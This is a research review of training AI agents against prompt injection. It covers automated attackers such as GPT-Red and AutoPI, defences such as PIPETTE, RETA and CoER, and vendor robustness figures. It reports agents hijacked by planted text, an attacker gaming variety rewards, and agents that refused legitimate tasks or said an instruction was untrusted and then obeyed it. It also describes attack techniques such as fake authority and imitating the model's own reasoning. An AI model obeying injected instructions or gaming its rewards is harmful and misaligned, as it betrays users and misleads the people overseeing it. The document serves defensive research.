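| Training tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked by the worst attack, after retraining | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

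The percentages correspond to 385 tasks broken by PISmith and 187 by RL-Hammer, or about 19 and 23 attacks per broken task. The model trained on PISmith's attacks had therefore also seen successful injections in about twice as many situations, but it still did worse.

### How much 40 tasks can show

The two hijacking rates are about 48% and 28%, each with a margin of error of about 15 points because there were so few test tasks. If the samples were independent, the 20-point difference would have a margin of about 21 points, which is just wide enough to include zero.

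But both models faced the same 40 tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much their failures overlapped. Chance would produce a result this lopsided less than 1% of the time if one model's 11 failures were all among the other's 19, and about 20% of the time if none were. Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs, which were large when Agarwal and colleagues repeated MOSAIC's training.

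The same pattern appeared in three of the team's four set-ups. That adds only a little support, since four coin tosses give at least three heads 31% of the time. The team picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against the untrained model, so the rates from this stress test don't indicate how often an agent would fail on ordinary tasks.

Different attackers wrote the two collections, so they differ in more than size. Comparing a model trained on a random part of PISmith's collection with one trained on all of it would be a cleaner test of quantity. The experiment is a reason not to judge training data by the number of successful attacks, but it doesn't show that the extra attacks did harm.

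### One trick in many wordings

The team attributes this result to automated attackers settling on a few tricks that work. Suppose an attacker discovers that the email assistant obeys a planted instruction if the text first claims that the user's replies have already gone out. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker more likely to use this trick on the next task and less likely to try others. Once all eight attempts succeed with the same trick, the attacker has no incentive to look for another, so it produces thousands of variants of a few attacks. By the team's own measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early in training.

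The problem is older than prompt-injection research. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) described a trade-off between success and variety in attackers trained this way. PISmith and RL-Hammer have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording.

Wen and colleagues had tested several such checks on RL-Hammer by adding a reward for variety. The table shows how similar each version's attacks were to one another, so lower scores should mean more variety. BLEU measures shared words and phrases, and an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.

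| Variety reward | BLEU similarity | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a language model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language model's judgement | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each reward improved its own score with almost no loss in attack success. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found little real variety. The attacker trained on BLEU had changed capital letters and swapped words. The one trained on embeddings had put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection, which changed the text's overall meaning. The language-model judge also wrongly scored these attacks as almost completely different.

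*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same three universities, examined how training on such attacks affects a defender. The researchers added RL-Hammer's attacks, which had clustered around two templates, to a set of fixed ones and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the mixture. After training, the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper presents this rise as a failure to generalise, but the average rate over all the unseen families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The narrow training therefore helped against most new attacks, but not all. On clean inputs, the trained model completed 12 fewer tasks than the 60 it had completed before.

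### A reward for new techniques

PIPETTE, the Waterloo team's remedy, sorts successful attacks by technique. The attacker earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique it hasn't found before, so rewording an old attack earns no extra reward.

RETA, the method in He and colleagues' earlier paper, shows how a program can compute such a reward. A language model reads each injection and writes a short explanation of its strategy, leaving aside the particular wording. From the explanations collected so far, the program learns a dictionary of recurring elements. It then picks the few elements that best reconstruct the new explanation, and a judge rates from 1 to 5 how completely they account for the attack. With $s$ as that rating, the bonus is

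$$r_{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{s-1}{4}.$$

Another claim that the user's task is finished might get a rating of 5 and no bonus. If the attacker instead disguises its order as an item on the agent's to-do list, and the dictionary has nothing similar, the rating might be 2 and the bonus 0.75. Every 50 training steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary to include successful attacks rated 1 or 2, so the to-do list disguise soon loses its bonus too. RETA also gives the bonus to failed attacks, whereas PIPETTE gives it only to successful ones.

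To test the bonus, He and colleagues split the attacker's training into five phases and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each. Without the bonus, an unseen attack succeeded 20% of the time against the first defender and 25% against the fifth. With it, the rate fell from 50% to 20%. The final rates differ by only five percentage points, and most of the apparent improvement with the bonus comes from how weak the first defender was. The attacks did change as intended. Judged against a fixed dictionary, later attacks became less familiar with the bonus and more familiar without it.

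A reward for technique still relies on a language model's judgement, which RL-Hammer's attacker could fool. RETA's judge has a narrower task, since it only identifies which parts of the strategy the known elements explain. An irrelevant opening question shouldn't change its answer, but an attacker trained hard enough may find something that does.

### Checking each action against the request

PIPETTE changes the defender's training as well, requiring the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. An attacker can keep rewriting an email but can't change that request, so it is a more stable reference than a list of suspicious phrases. If the user asked only for replies to meeting requests, sending confidential mail to an outside address doesn't serve that purpose, even if the attacker's email makes it sound routine.

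In RETA, the agent writes this check out, and a judge assesses whether the agent has identified any content in the latest tool result that tries to redirect it, and whether its next tool calls follow from the user's task alone. The reward also has separate parts for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task. When He and colleagues added written checks to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. The number of hard cases broken by an adaptive search fell from 16 to 11 out of 40.

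The second condition is difficult to apply when the agent needs information or guidance from a tool, as with the emailed verification code in RAISED's example. He et al. found runs in which RETA's model treated necessary data as unsafe and abandoned the user's task along with the attack. In other runs, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then followed it, much as other models had refused in words while making the call. Their reward was based on the final outcome and the reasoning, but not on whether each tool call matched the reasoning before it.

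These failures show up in the utility figures. Averaged over six adaptive attacks on 40 hard cases, RETA cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B to 2.9%, compared with 12.5% for Meta SecAlign. But it completed only 55.8% of the users' tasks under attack, while Meta SecAlign completed 69.2%.

PIPETTE's results on AgentDojo are strong against fixed attacks, which succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on both small models the team trained. Attackers that revised their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 4 of the 40 hard tasks (10%) on the three models tested this way. With so few tasks, the underlying rate behind that 10% could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%.

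The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks (64.95%), compared with 60 (61.86%) for the original. A difference of three tasks is too small to show an improvement, but the result makes a large loss of ordinary usefulness unlikely.

More revisions would probably break more tasks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. That test used different scenarios and a much stronger attacker, so the percentages aren't comparable with PIPETTE's, but they show how much a longer search can help an attacker.

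### Working through a list of techniques

PIPETTE relies on its attacker to find new techniques by chance. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) instead starts from a published list that groups injections by how they are built, in six classes with 34 techniques and 132 finer variants. The techniques include claiming authority, imitating the format of a system message, switching language and presenting the injected instruction as part of a story.

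AutoPI, which needs no training, first tries a known attack. A language model then writes one injection for each of the 132 variants, tailored to the user's task and the attacker's goal. If an injection fails, a judge reads the record of the run and explains why it failed, and the model writes up to three new versions that keep the same technique. The search stops at the first success and makes at most 529 attempts per scenario. A second strategy skips the variants and keeps reworking the known attack.

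Damianakis and Psounis compared both with rival attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner builds a library of successful strategies in advance, and Climbing the Hill trains its attacker against increasingly robust models. The success rates below are at no more than equal compute, and the technique counts come from runs in which the rivals had more attempts.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked at least once |
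|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| AutoPI, reworking a known attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |

The attacker that broke the most scenarios used a narrow range of attacks. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful injections contained a claim of authority. A developer who chose an attacker by its success rate would pick this one and get a repetitive training set. PISmith's collection may have looked better than it was for this reason.

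AutoPI leads in coverage partly because the same list of techniques guides its search and scores the result. Its lead also shrinks when each attacker contributes the same number of successes. With 98 each, AutoPI covers 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. Damianakis and Psounis also measured variety with embeddings, which don't depend on the list. PIMiner matched AutoPI on one of these measures and beat it on another, although AutoPI led on the scenarios that the known attack couldn't break. Embeddings may be unreliable here, because RL-Hammer's attacker had manipulated them easily.

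Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model, the attacks succeeded too rarely to compare them well. AutoPI succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, the best competing methods in 5, and the known attack alone in 4.

Damianakis and Psounis argue that varied attacks make better training data, but their experiments compare attackers and don't include a defender trained on AutoPI's output. A fixed list is also limited to techniques that someone has already described, while PIPETTE's bonus could in principle lead an attacker to new ones.

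### Building new environments

Training attacks can also occur in too few places. The first SecAlign's training data, for example, had injections only at the end. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to vary where attacks occur more widely by having language models build whole environments.

A model infers from sample tasks what kind of system would be involved and writes it as a working program with records, rules and tools. One agent tries out the tools and another checks whether they behave correctly. The program then looks for places where an attacker could write free text that the agent would later read, such as a comment or an email body. It runs the user's task without an attack to see which of these places the agent visits, and plants an injection there. As in AgentDojo, code checks the final state for both the user's task and the injected one.

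This produced 60 environments for training and 28 different ones for testing. The training set has 1,040 attacked tasks. Mou and colleagues used 711 for supervised fine-tuning on successful clean runs and 329 for reinforcement learning under attack, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - R_{\text{injected}}.$$

If each part is either 0 or 1, an agent that completes the user's task and ignores the injection earns 1, and one that completes only the attacker's task earns −1. Doing nothing earns 0, so the agent can't get the full reward by refusing. Completing both tasks also earns 0, even though an agent that pays the user's bill and sends money to a thief has done far more damage than one that does nothing.

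The table shows the results, with user tasks measured under attack.

| Model | New environments: user tasks | New environments: attack success | AgentDojo: user tasks | AgentDojo: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% | 25.1% | 30.0% | 14.2% |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 67.3% | 29.9% | 37.9% | 14.7% |
| after full training | 70.7% | 22.8% | 41.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 29.2% |
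| after supervised fine-tuning | 74.2% | 22.5% | 45.8% | 27.8% |
| after full training | 75.9% | 18.1% | 52.1% | 18.3% |

For Qwen3-4B, the small fall in attack success from 25.1% to 22.8% understates what the adversarial part achieved, because supervised fine-tuning had made the model much better at using tools and, with that, slightly better at carrying out attacks. The improvement on AgentDojo, whose environments Mou and colleagues did not build, suggests that some of the resistance carries over to unfamiliar settings. Attacks still succeeded about one time in five on the larger model. No experiment trained a model on the same number of attacks in fewer environments, so it isn't clear how much the variety of environments contributed.

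ToolHazard varies the setting but presents attacks in only six ways, and in its tests, success depended heavily on the presentation. In the new environments, the success rate against GPT-5 ranged from 1% for an old combination of standard tricks to 59% for text that interfered with the agent's choice of tools. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, text that interfered with tool choice succeeded only 33% of the time, while text that altered the model's criteria for reasoning succeeded 63% of the time. An attacker that settles on the best method against one model can therefore miss another model's worst weakness. Training an attacker and a defender together, as OpenAI does in GPT-Red, at least lets the attacks change as the defender improves.

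## GPT-Red: training an attacker and a defender against each other

GPT-Red is a language model that writes prompt injections. OpenAI trained it through self-play, against defenders that were learning to resist it at the same time, and published the method in July 2026. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Attack success rates on OpenAI's own tests have since fallen close to zero, but only a small part of the published evidence isolates the effect of self-play.

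### OpenAI's earlier attackers

OpenAI was already training attackers in 2024. For *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to plant instructions in web search results, rewarding it whenever it misled the target. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to disregard the planted text. The training injections appeared only in browsing results, but the model also became more resistant to injections from other tools. It did worse on two over-refusal tests made up of borderline but harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working and planned more explicit adversarial training.

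OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that targets the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. It could test a draft attack in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before submitting it. In one attack it found, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but did not publish attack success rates from before and after the training. The company thinks prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved.

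For IH-Challenge (March 2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker with fixed parameters. The attacker tried to make the model break rules that are easy to follow, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering in valid JSON, so a failure usually reflects the model's priorities rather than its ability. A short Python program can check each answer. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal set of fixed attacks against agents, robustness rose from 44% to 100%, even though the conflicts used in training mostly concerned the content and format of chat answers.

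Guo and colleagues also measured the effect of including harmless requests that look forbidden. Without them, robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Human attackers who could revise their messages, and who competed for cash bounties, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version. They also made more attempts against the trained version, averaging 52 per task instead of 33. But when Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily. They ended their paper by asking what would happen if the attacker and the model trained at the same time.

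### One round of self-play

Suppose the task is again to answer the week's meeting requests. The training program picks this task, a defender from among several, and a place where an outsider could write, for instance the body of the third email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a password to an outside address. The attacker sees the user's latest message and the original email, but can't change the system message, the tools or any privileged file.

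The attacker submits a draft to a testing tool, which inserts the text into the email and lets the defender continue from there. The tool returns the defender's actions, feedback from judge models and often the probabilities the defender gave to its tokens. The attacker can use these probabilities to choose which failed draft to revise. For example, if the forbidden call hypothetically has a probability of 0.01% with one draft and 1% with another, both will nearly always fail, but the second is the better one to revise. The attacker can also write code that tries many variants at once. When it stops revising or runs out of time, it submits a final text, and the program discards the trial runs.

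Language models and code then check whether the attack is valid, for example whether its format and length fit the place where it will be inserted. The attacker gets no reward for an invalid attack. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and resumes the defender from that point. The attacker gets a reward if the defender sends the password. The defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing the replies, so it gains little by giving up at the first suspicious sentence. Reinforcement learning updates both models before the next round.

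The validity check stops the attacker from winning by means that no outsider would have. It also keeps the defender's task possible. For example, when the attacker replaces an image that the defender needs, such as a scanned financial document, the new image must still contain the facts that answer the user's question.

Attackers also exploit flaws in the scoring. In one direct-injection task, the system message forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. Training on many such cases could teach a defender to avoid Chinese without making it any better at deciding which instructions take priority. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often make such ambiguous requests, and warn that noise in the labels and rewards prevents any model from scoring 100% on some tests.

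GPT-Red has more information than most real attackers, who can't read token probabilities or practice against an exact copy of the agent. But it has less freedom in some ways, since it can edit only one tool result or a limited set of files.

### Several defenders instead of one

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, a repetition that PIPETTE also found in fixed attack collections. With several defenders that each resist different attacks, no single type of attack earns the reward against all of them, so the attacker has to look for each model's weakness.

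Wallace and colleagues checked this by training an attacker against nine frozen models and replaying each successful attack on the other models. Some attacks failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to their targets. This is better evidence of variety than a score for how different the texts look, because RL-Hammer's attacker learned to manipulate such a score. Still, an attack can fail on another model because of its wording alone, even if it uses the same trick as an attack that works on that model.

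Updating the defenders during training also seems to have helped the attacker keep its earlier skills while learning new ones. When the team trained only the attacker, the attacker became better against the defender it faced but worse against unfamiliar ones. In self-play, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier versions at breaking every version of the defender.

### Turning ordinary tasks into attack scenarios

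ToolHazard built its environments from scratch, but OpenAI already had many tasks for teaching its models to do research on the web, use email and calendars, call developers' tools and write code. For most of GPT-Red's training, OpenAI interrupted tool calls in these tasks and let the attacker edit the results.

This gives the attacker about as wide a range of situations as the defender's ordinary training covers. It also makes the defender's reward easier to compute, because tasks already used to train ability come with some way to judge whether the model completed them. When OpenAI adds a new kind of task, it can turn those tasks into attack scenarios too. GPT-Red can also attack agents that read images, for instance by placing an instruction on a receipt, though it has had less training on these attacks and on multi-turn attacks.

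OpenAI trained GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5, with about as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on recent GPT-5 models. The defenders were earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5.

In a post about the work of Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a 2025 public competition, while human competitors succeeded in 13%. Search accounts for part of this gap, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and much better once it could use the testing tool. GPT-Red did better still. These results don't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because a person may think of a scenario or a kind of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

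GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

### Comparing frozen and self-play attackers

A small controlled experiment gives the most direct evidence that self-play produces better defenders. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model on IH-Challenge tasks against each of three kinds of attacker. The first was a prompted model with fixed parameters and no access to the defender. The second also had fixed parameters but could refine its attacks with the testing tool. The third trained alongside the defender. The defender trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct prompt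 injections in tests outside the training data.

Because the main planned difference between these runs was the attacker, the result supports a causal claim. But it concerns direct injections in chat, where the model had to follow a rule from the system or developer message. It doesn't show that self-play has the same advantage over frozen attackers when the injection arrives in an email and the agent must also finish a long task. Training the attacker also takes extra computing power, which a developer with a fixed amount might prefer to use for more attacks from a good frozen attacker.

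GPT-5.6 was trained differently from the defender in this experiment. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red first, then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. Self-play had made GPT-Red a strong attacker, but its parameters no longer changed as GPT-5.6 improved.

### GPT-5.6 under attack

The main results for GPT-5.6 come from several tests that differ in who wrote the attacks and how OpenAI selected them.

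| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red, refining its text against GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Original 2025 competition attacks | Human competitors | None succeeded |
| Strong attacks and scenarios left out of training | Mostly GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Imitations of the model's own reasoning | An attacker specialised in this technique | Resisted 95.9% |
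| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |

The range from 50% to 89% looks poor beside the other results because OpenAI chose these attacks to be hard. For one set, it ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept whole datasets and all of agentic coding out of training. These tests are the best measure of how far the training carries over to unfamiliar situations, and they show that the model still had considerable weaknesses.

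For the copy of the competition, OpenAI averaged the success rate over all attempts, so the figure of under 4% can't be compared with the 84% of scenarios that GPT-Red broke on GPT-5.1. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the average success rate of indirect attacks as 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% for two other versions, Terra and Luna. If each attempt had a 3.77% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 32% of the time.

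This test was adaptive in that GPT-Red could revise its text after seeing GPT-5.6's responses. It was also harsher than an attack on a finished product, because OpenAI ran it without the safeguards outside the model. But GPT-Red had supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 had already been trained against its style. A harder test would train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6, as Guo and colleagues did with their attacker and GPT-5-Mini.

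### Differences between model generations

The most striking improvement is on attacks in which the planted text imitates the model's own earlier reasoning. The model may then follow an instruction in that text as if it were its own decision. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

This comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 had been trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, but not on attacks from strong automated attackers. GPT-5.6 came several releases later, and changes in its general ability, other training data or reasoning could also have helped. The choice of attacks also widens the gap. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this technique when it worked well on the models of the time, so a later model trained against such an attacker was likely to resist it better.

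The steady decline in attack success from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 has the same limitation. OpenAI used increasingly strong predecessors of GPT-Red over this period, so we would expect this trend if the method worked. The paper dates their first use to GPT-5.2 and the post dates it to GPT-5.3, which makes it harder to tell which model was the last one trained without them. To measure GPT-Red's contribution, OpenAI would need to train two versions of GPT-5.6 that differ only in whether their training included its attacks. This would be expensive at full scale, but running the experiment on a smaller model with real tools would be more informative than another comparison between releases.

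### Over-refusal and ordinary ability

OpenAI reports that it tested GPT-5.6 on general abilities and on tasks designed to reveal over-refusal, and that normal capabilities were unaffected. This is plausible because the defender was rewarded for finishing the task, so one that always refused would have done badly in training. But OpenAI's post gives no scores for either kind of test, so readers can't check whether capabilities dropped slightly, by an amount OpenAI found acceptable, or not at all.

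The results for IH-Challenge show why the scores matter, since a general statement that capabilities were unaffected could conceal modest losses. OpenAI published the results in a table headed "No capability regressions". Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, staying at 83% on one test and moving from 93% to 94% on the other. But the model's win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences for its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Many developers would accept these losses for the gain in robustness.

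### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resists 99.99% of direct injections in the company's tests, and drops two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them. It also compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks and on tasks where an agent could do damage by accident. Lower figures are better in this comparison.

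| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections, average per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Obeyed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Harmful outcomes in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The improvement was much larger on tests that resemble the training. Failures became about 18 times rarer against OpenAI's own automated attacker, but only about three times rarer on 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The different number of attempts doesn't explain this gap. If attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to failure rates of about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, which is still only a factor of about 3.5. Some of the gain on Gray Swan's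 attacks may also come from safeguards outside the model, which were enabled for Astra's result.

The message board test is a further sign that a model that resists GPT-Red can still be vulnerable to other attacks. In this test, an agent with a browsing task has no internet connection but finds a simulated message board, where posts encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs, although it had resisted over 96% of the automated indirect attacks. OpenAI repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure is not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

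In the workplace tasks, the danger comes from ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. An agent might make a purchase that nobody approved or send data to the wrong person. Rules about when to ask for confirmation cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes by more than half but made little difference to Astra, which did better without the rules than Sol did with them. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so it may already have learned much of what the rules require. Astra's most common failure without the rules was unauthorised transactions, at 6.8%.

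The system card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to refuse harmless requests and handles harmful ones more safely. This comparison covers requests in general and doesn't separate the effect of injection training from that of the rest of Astra's training.

### CoER: the same idea with a small model

In September 2026, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues at South China University of Technology published *CoER*, a smaller experiment that gives more evidence about which part of the training makes it effective. They trained Qwen3.5-9B as both attacker and defender. GPT-Red rehearses its attack beforehand and usually edits one place, while CoER's attacker can plant text at several points in the same run and adapt each injection to the defender's response to the previous one. Against the untrained model, an attacker limited to three injections succeeded 38.8% of the time with this feedback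 and 29.6% without it.

Training begins by fine-tuning the attacker on successful attacks written by stronger models. Attacker and defender then train against each other by reinforcement learning. Each also faces earlier versions of its opponent, so that the defender doesn't forget old attacks and the attacker meets different defences. The defender's reward is

$$R_D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attack fails and the task succeeds,} \\ -0.2 & \text{if the attack fails and the task fails,} \\ -1 & \text{if the attack succeeds.} \end{cases}$$

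Unlike ToolHazard's reward, this one gives the lowest possible score to an agent that does both the user's task and the attacker's. It also discourages stopping unless the danger is great. If continuing leads to a successful attack with probability $p$ and to a safely completed task otherwise, the expected reward is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$, which is higher than the −0.2 for stopping as long as $p$ is below 0.6. This guards well against over-refusal, but an agent that handles payments should stop long before the risk reaches 60%.

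In the final stage, the trained attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The program keeps the runs in which these models completed the task and resisted the attack, adds some successful runs without an injection, and fine-tunes the defender on the resulting 5,760 examples. The table shows the effect of each addition. "Safe completion" means the agent finished the user's task and did not carry out the attacker's.

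| Training of the defender | Tasks completed without attack | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Safe completion under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks | 75.6% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Against an attacker in training | 80.0% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Also against earlier attackers | 79.2% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Then fine-tuning on the teachers' runs (CoER) | 80.5% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

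The defender remained useful on ordinary tasks and may have improved slightly at them. Most of its improvement in resisting attacks came from copying the teachers. Training the attacker and defender together worked only a little better than training against fixed attacks, and a quarter of the adaptive attacks still succeeded.

To find out whether the trained attackers were needed at all, Zhang and colleagues varied the starting model and the attacks that the teachers faced, with the same number of examples each time. These are the shares of adaptive attacks that succeeded after fine-tuning:

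| Starting model | Teachers faced fixed attacks | Teachers faced trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained defender | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Defender after joint training | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Fine-tuning an untrained model on the teachers' responses to fixed attacks already did better than all the reinforcement learning in the previous table. The trained attackers then reduced the remaining failures by preparing the defender and drawing more useful examples from the teachers. A company that builds the most capable models may have no stronger teacher to copy, so learning from a teacher is more useful to developers of small models than to OpenAI.

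Against the standard fixed attacks, CoER cut attack success from 13.3% to 2.2% on AgentDojo and from 31.8% to 2.5% on AgentDyn. The share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 84.6% to 86.3% on AgentDojo and from 54.3% to 66.8% on AgentDyn. But in the travel tasks, fine-tuning on the teachers' runs lowered safe completion by 15 points, although attacks succeeded no more often than before.

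In AgentLAB, a separate test in which GPT-5.4 writes adaptive attacks, the attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time against the untrained model, 15.8% after joint training and 14.1% after fine-tuning on the teachers' runs. Joint training therefore provided nearly all the protection against this unfamiliar attacker. Fine-tuning, which had looked decisive in the team's own tests, lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points.

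Zhang and colleagues also gave four saved attackers two attempts each at every case in their own test, and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 5.0% of cases. When they trained an attacker further against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate peaked at 0.6%. As with PISmith and RAISED, such a low rate may only mean that the attacker had too few successes to learn from. CoER's attackers start from the same Qwen model as its defender, which the team names as a limitation. The 14.1% from AgentLAB is therefore probably a better estimate than the 0.2% of how CoER would perform against an attacker it wasn't trained against.

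## Claude and Gemini: trained resistance with and without outside safeguards

OpenAI's results on Gray Swan's attacks don't separate the effect of GPT-6 Astra's training from the effect of safeguards outside the model. Anthropic tests most Claude models both with and without such safeguards. Its figures show large gains from training in some releases and losses in others. The safeguards produce most of the near-zero results in its browser products.

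### Rewarding the model for recognising an attack

Anthropic was already training Claude against prompt injection in October 2024. Willison (2024) quotes its description of two Claude 3.5 models as "specifically trained on adversarial interactions". Anthropic was referring to direct injections, which are attacks by a malicious user. For agents that operate a computer, it also recommended a dedicated virtual machine, limited access to sensitive data, a restricted list of websites and human supervision of sensitive tasks.

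Anthropic gave a fuller description in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5. It planted injections in simulated web content and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for identifying the malicious instructions and refusing to follow them, even when they sounded urgent or authoritative. SecAlign and RAISED instead train a model to carry on as if the planted text were not there. A model trained to recognise attacks can warn the user, but it can also raise false alarms.

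Anthropic does not mention a reward for finishing the user's task, which OpenAI included for the defenders in GPT-Red's training. False alarms were evidently a problem, because Anthropic lists fewer false alarms and less disruption to legitimate tasks among the improvements in Claude Opus 4.8. None of these publications compares two versions of a model that differ only in their injection training, so a score "without safeguards" reflects everything Anthropic did to the model, including changes unrelated to security.

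### The browser tests of November 2025

For the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested four models in its Chrome extension. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each simulated web environment. The safeguards were classifiers that scan untrusted content and adjust Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

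| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate by about two-fifths. Adding the improved safeguards to either model cut it by more than four-fifths. The original safeguards had little effect, so adding a layer outside the model does not guarantee strong protection. Sonnet 4.5 was no more resistant than Sonnet 4, and the small Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than both.

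The 1.4% is a rate per attempt, so it understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test of the same model, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate still represents meaningful risk.

### A harder browser test

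Attacks on Opus 4.8 almost never succeeded in Anthropic's previous browser test, so the company replaced the test. Professional red-teamers, people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses, searched for new attacks in more complex websites. Anthropic collected 129 environments, kept them out of training and allowed ten attempts in each. Attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 without safeguards. This rate can't be compared with the 8.0% for Opus 4.5 on the old test, because both the attacks and the websites had changed.

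Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, again reports results on 129 environments. It repeats the old figures for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the test is probably the same, but the safeguards differ. Those for Opus 4.8 relied on probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal states to flag tool results that look like injected instructions. The later tests used auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

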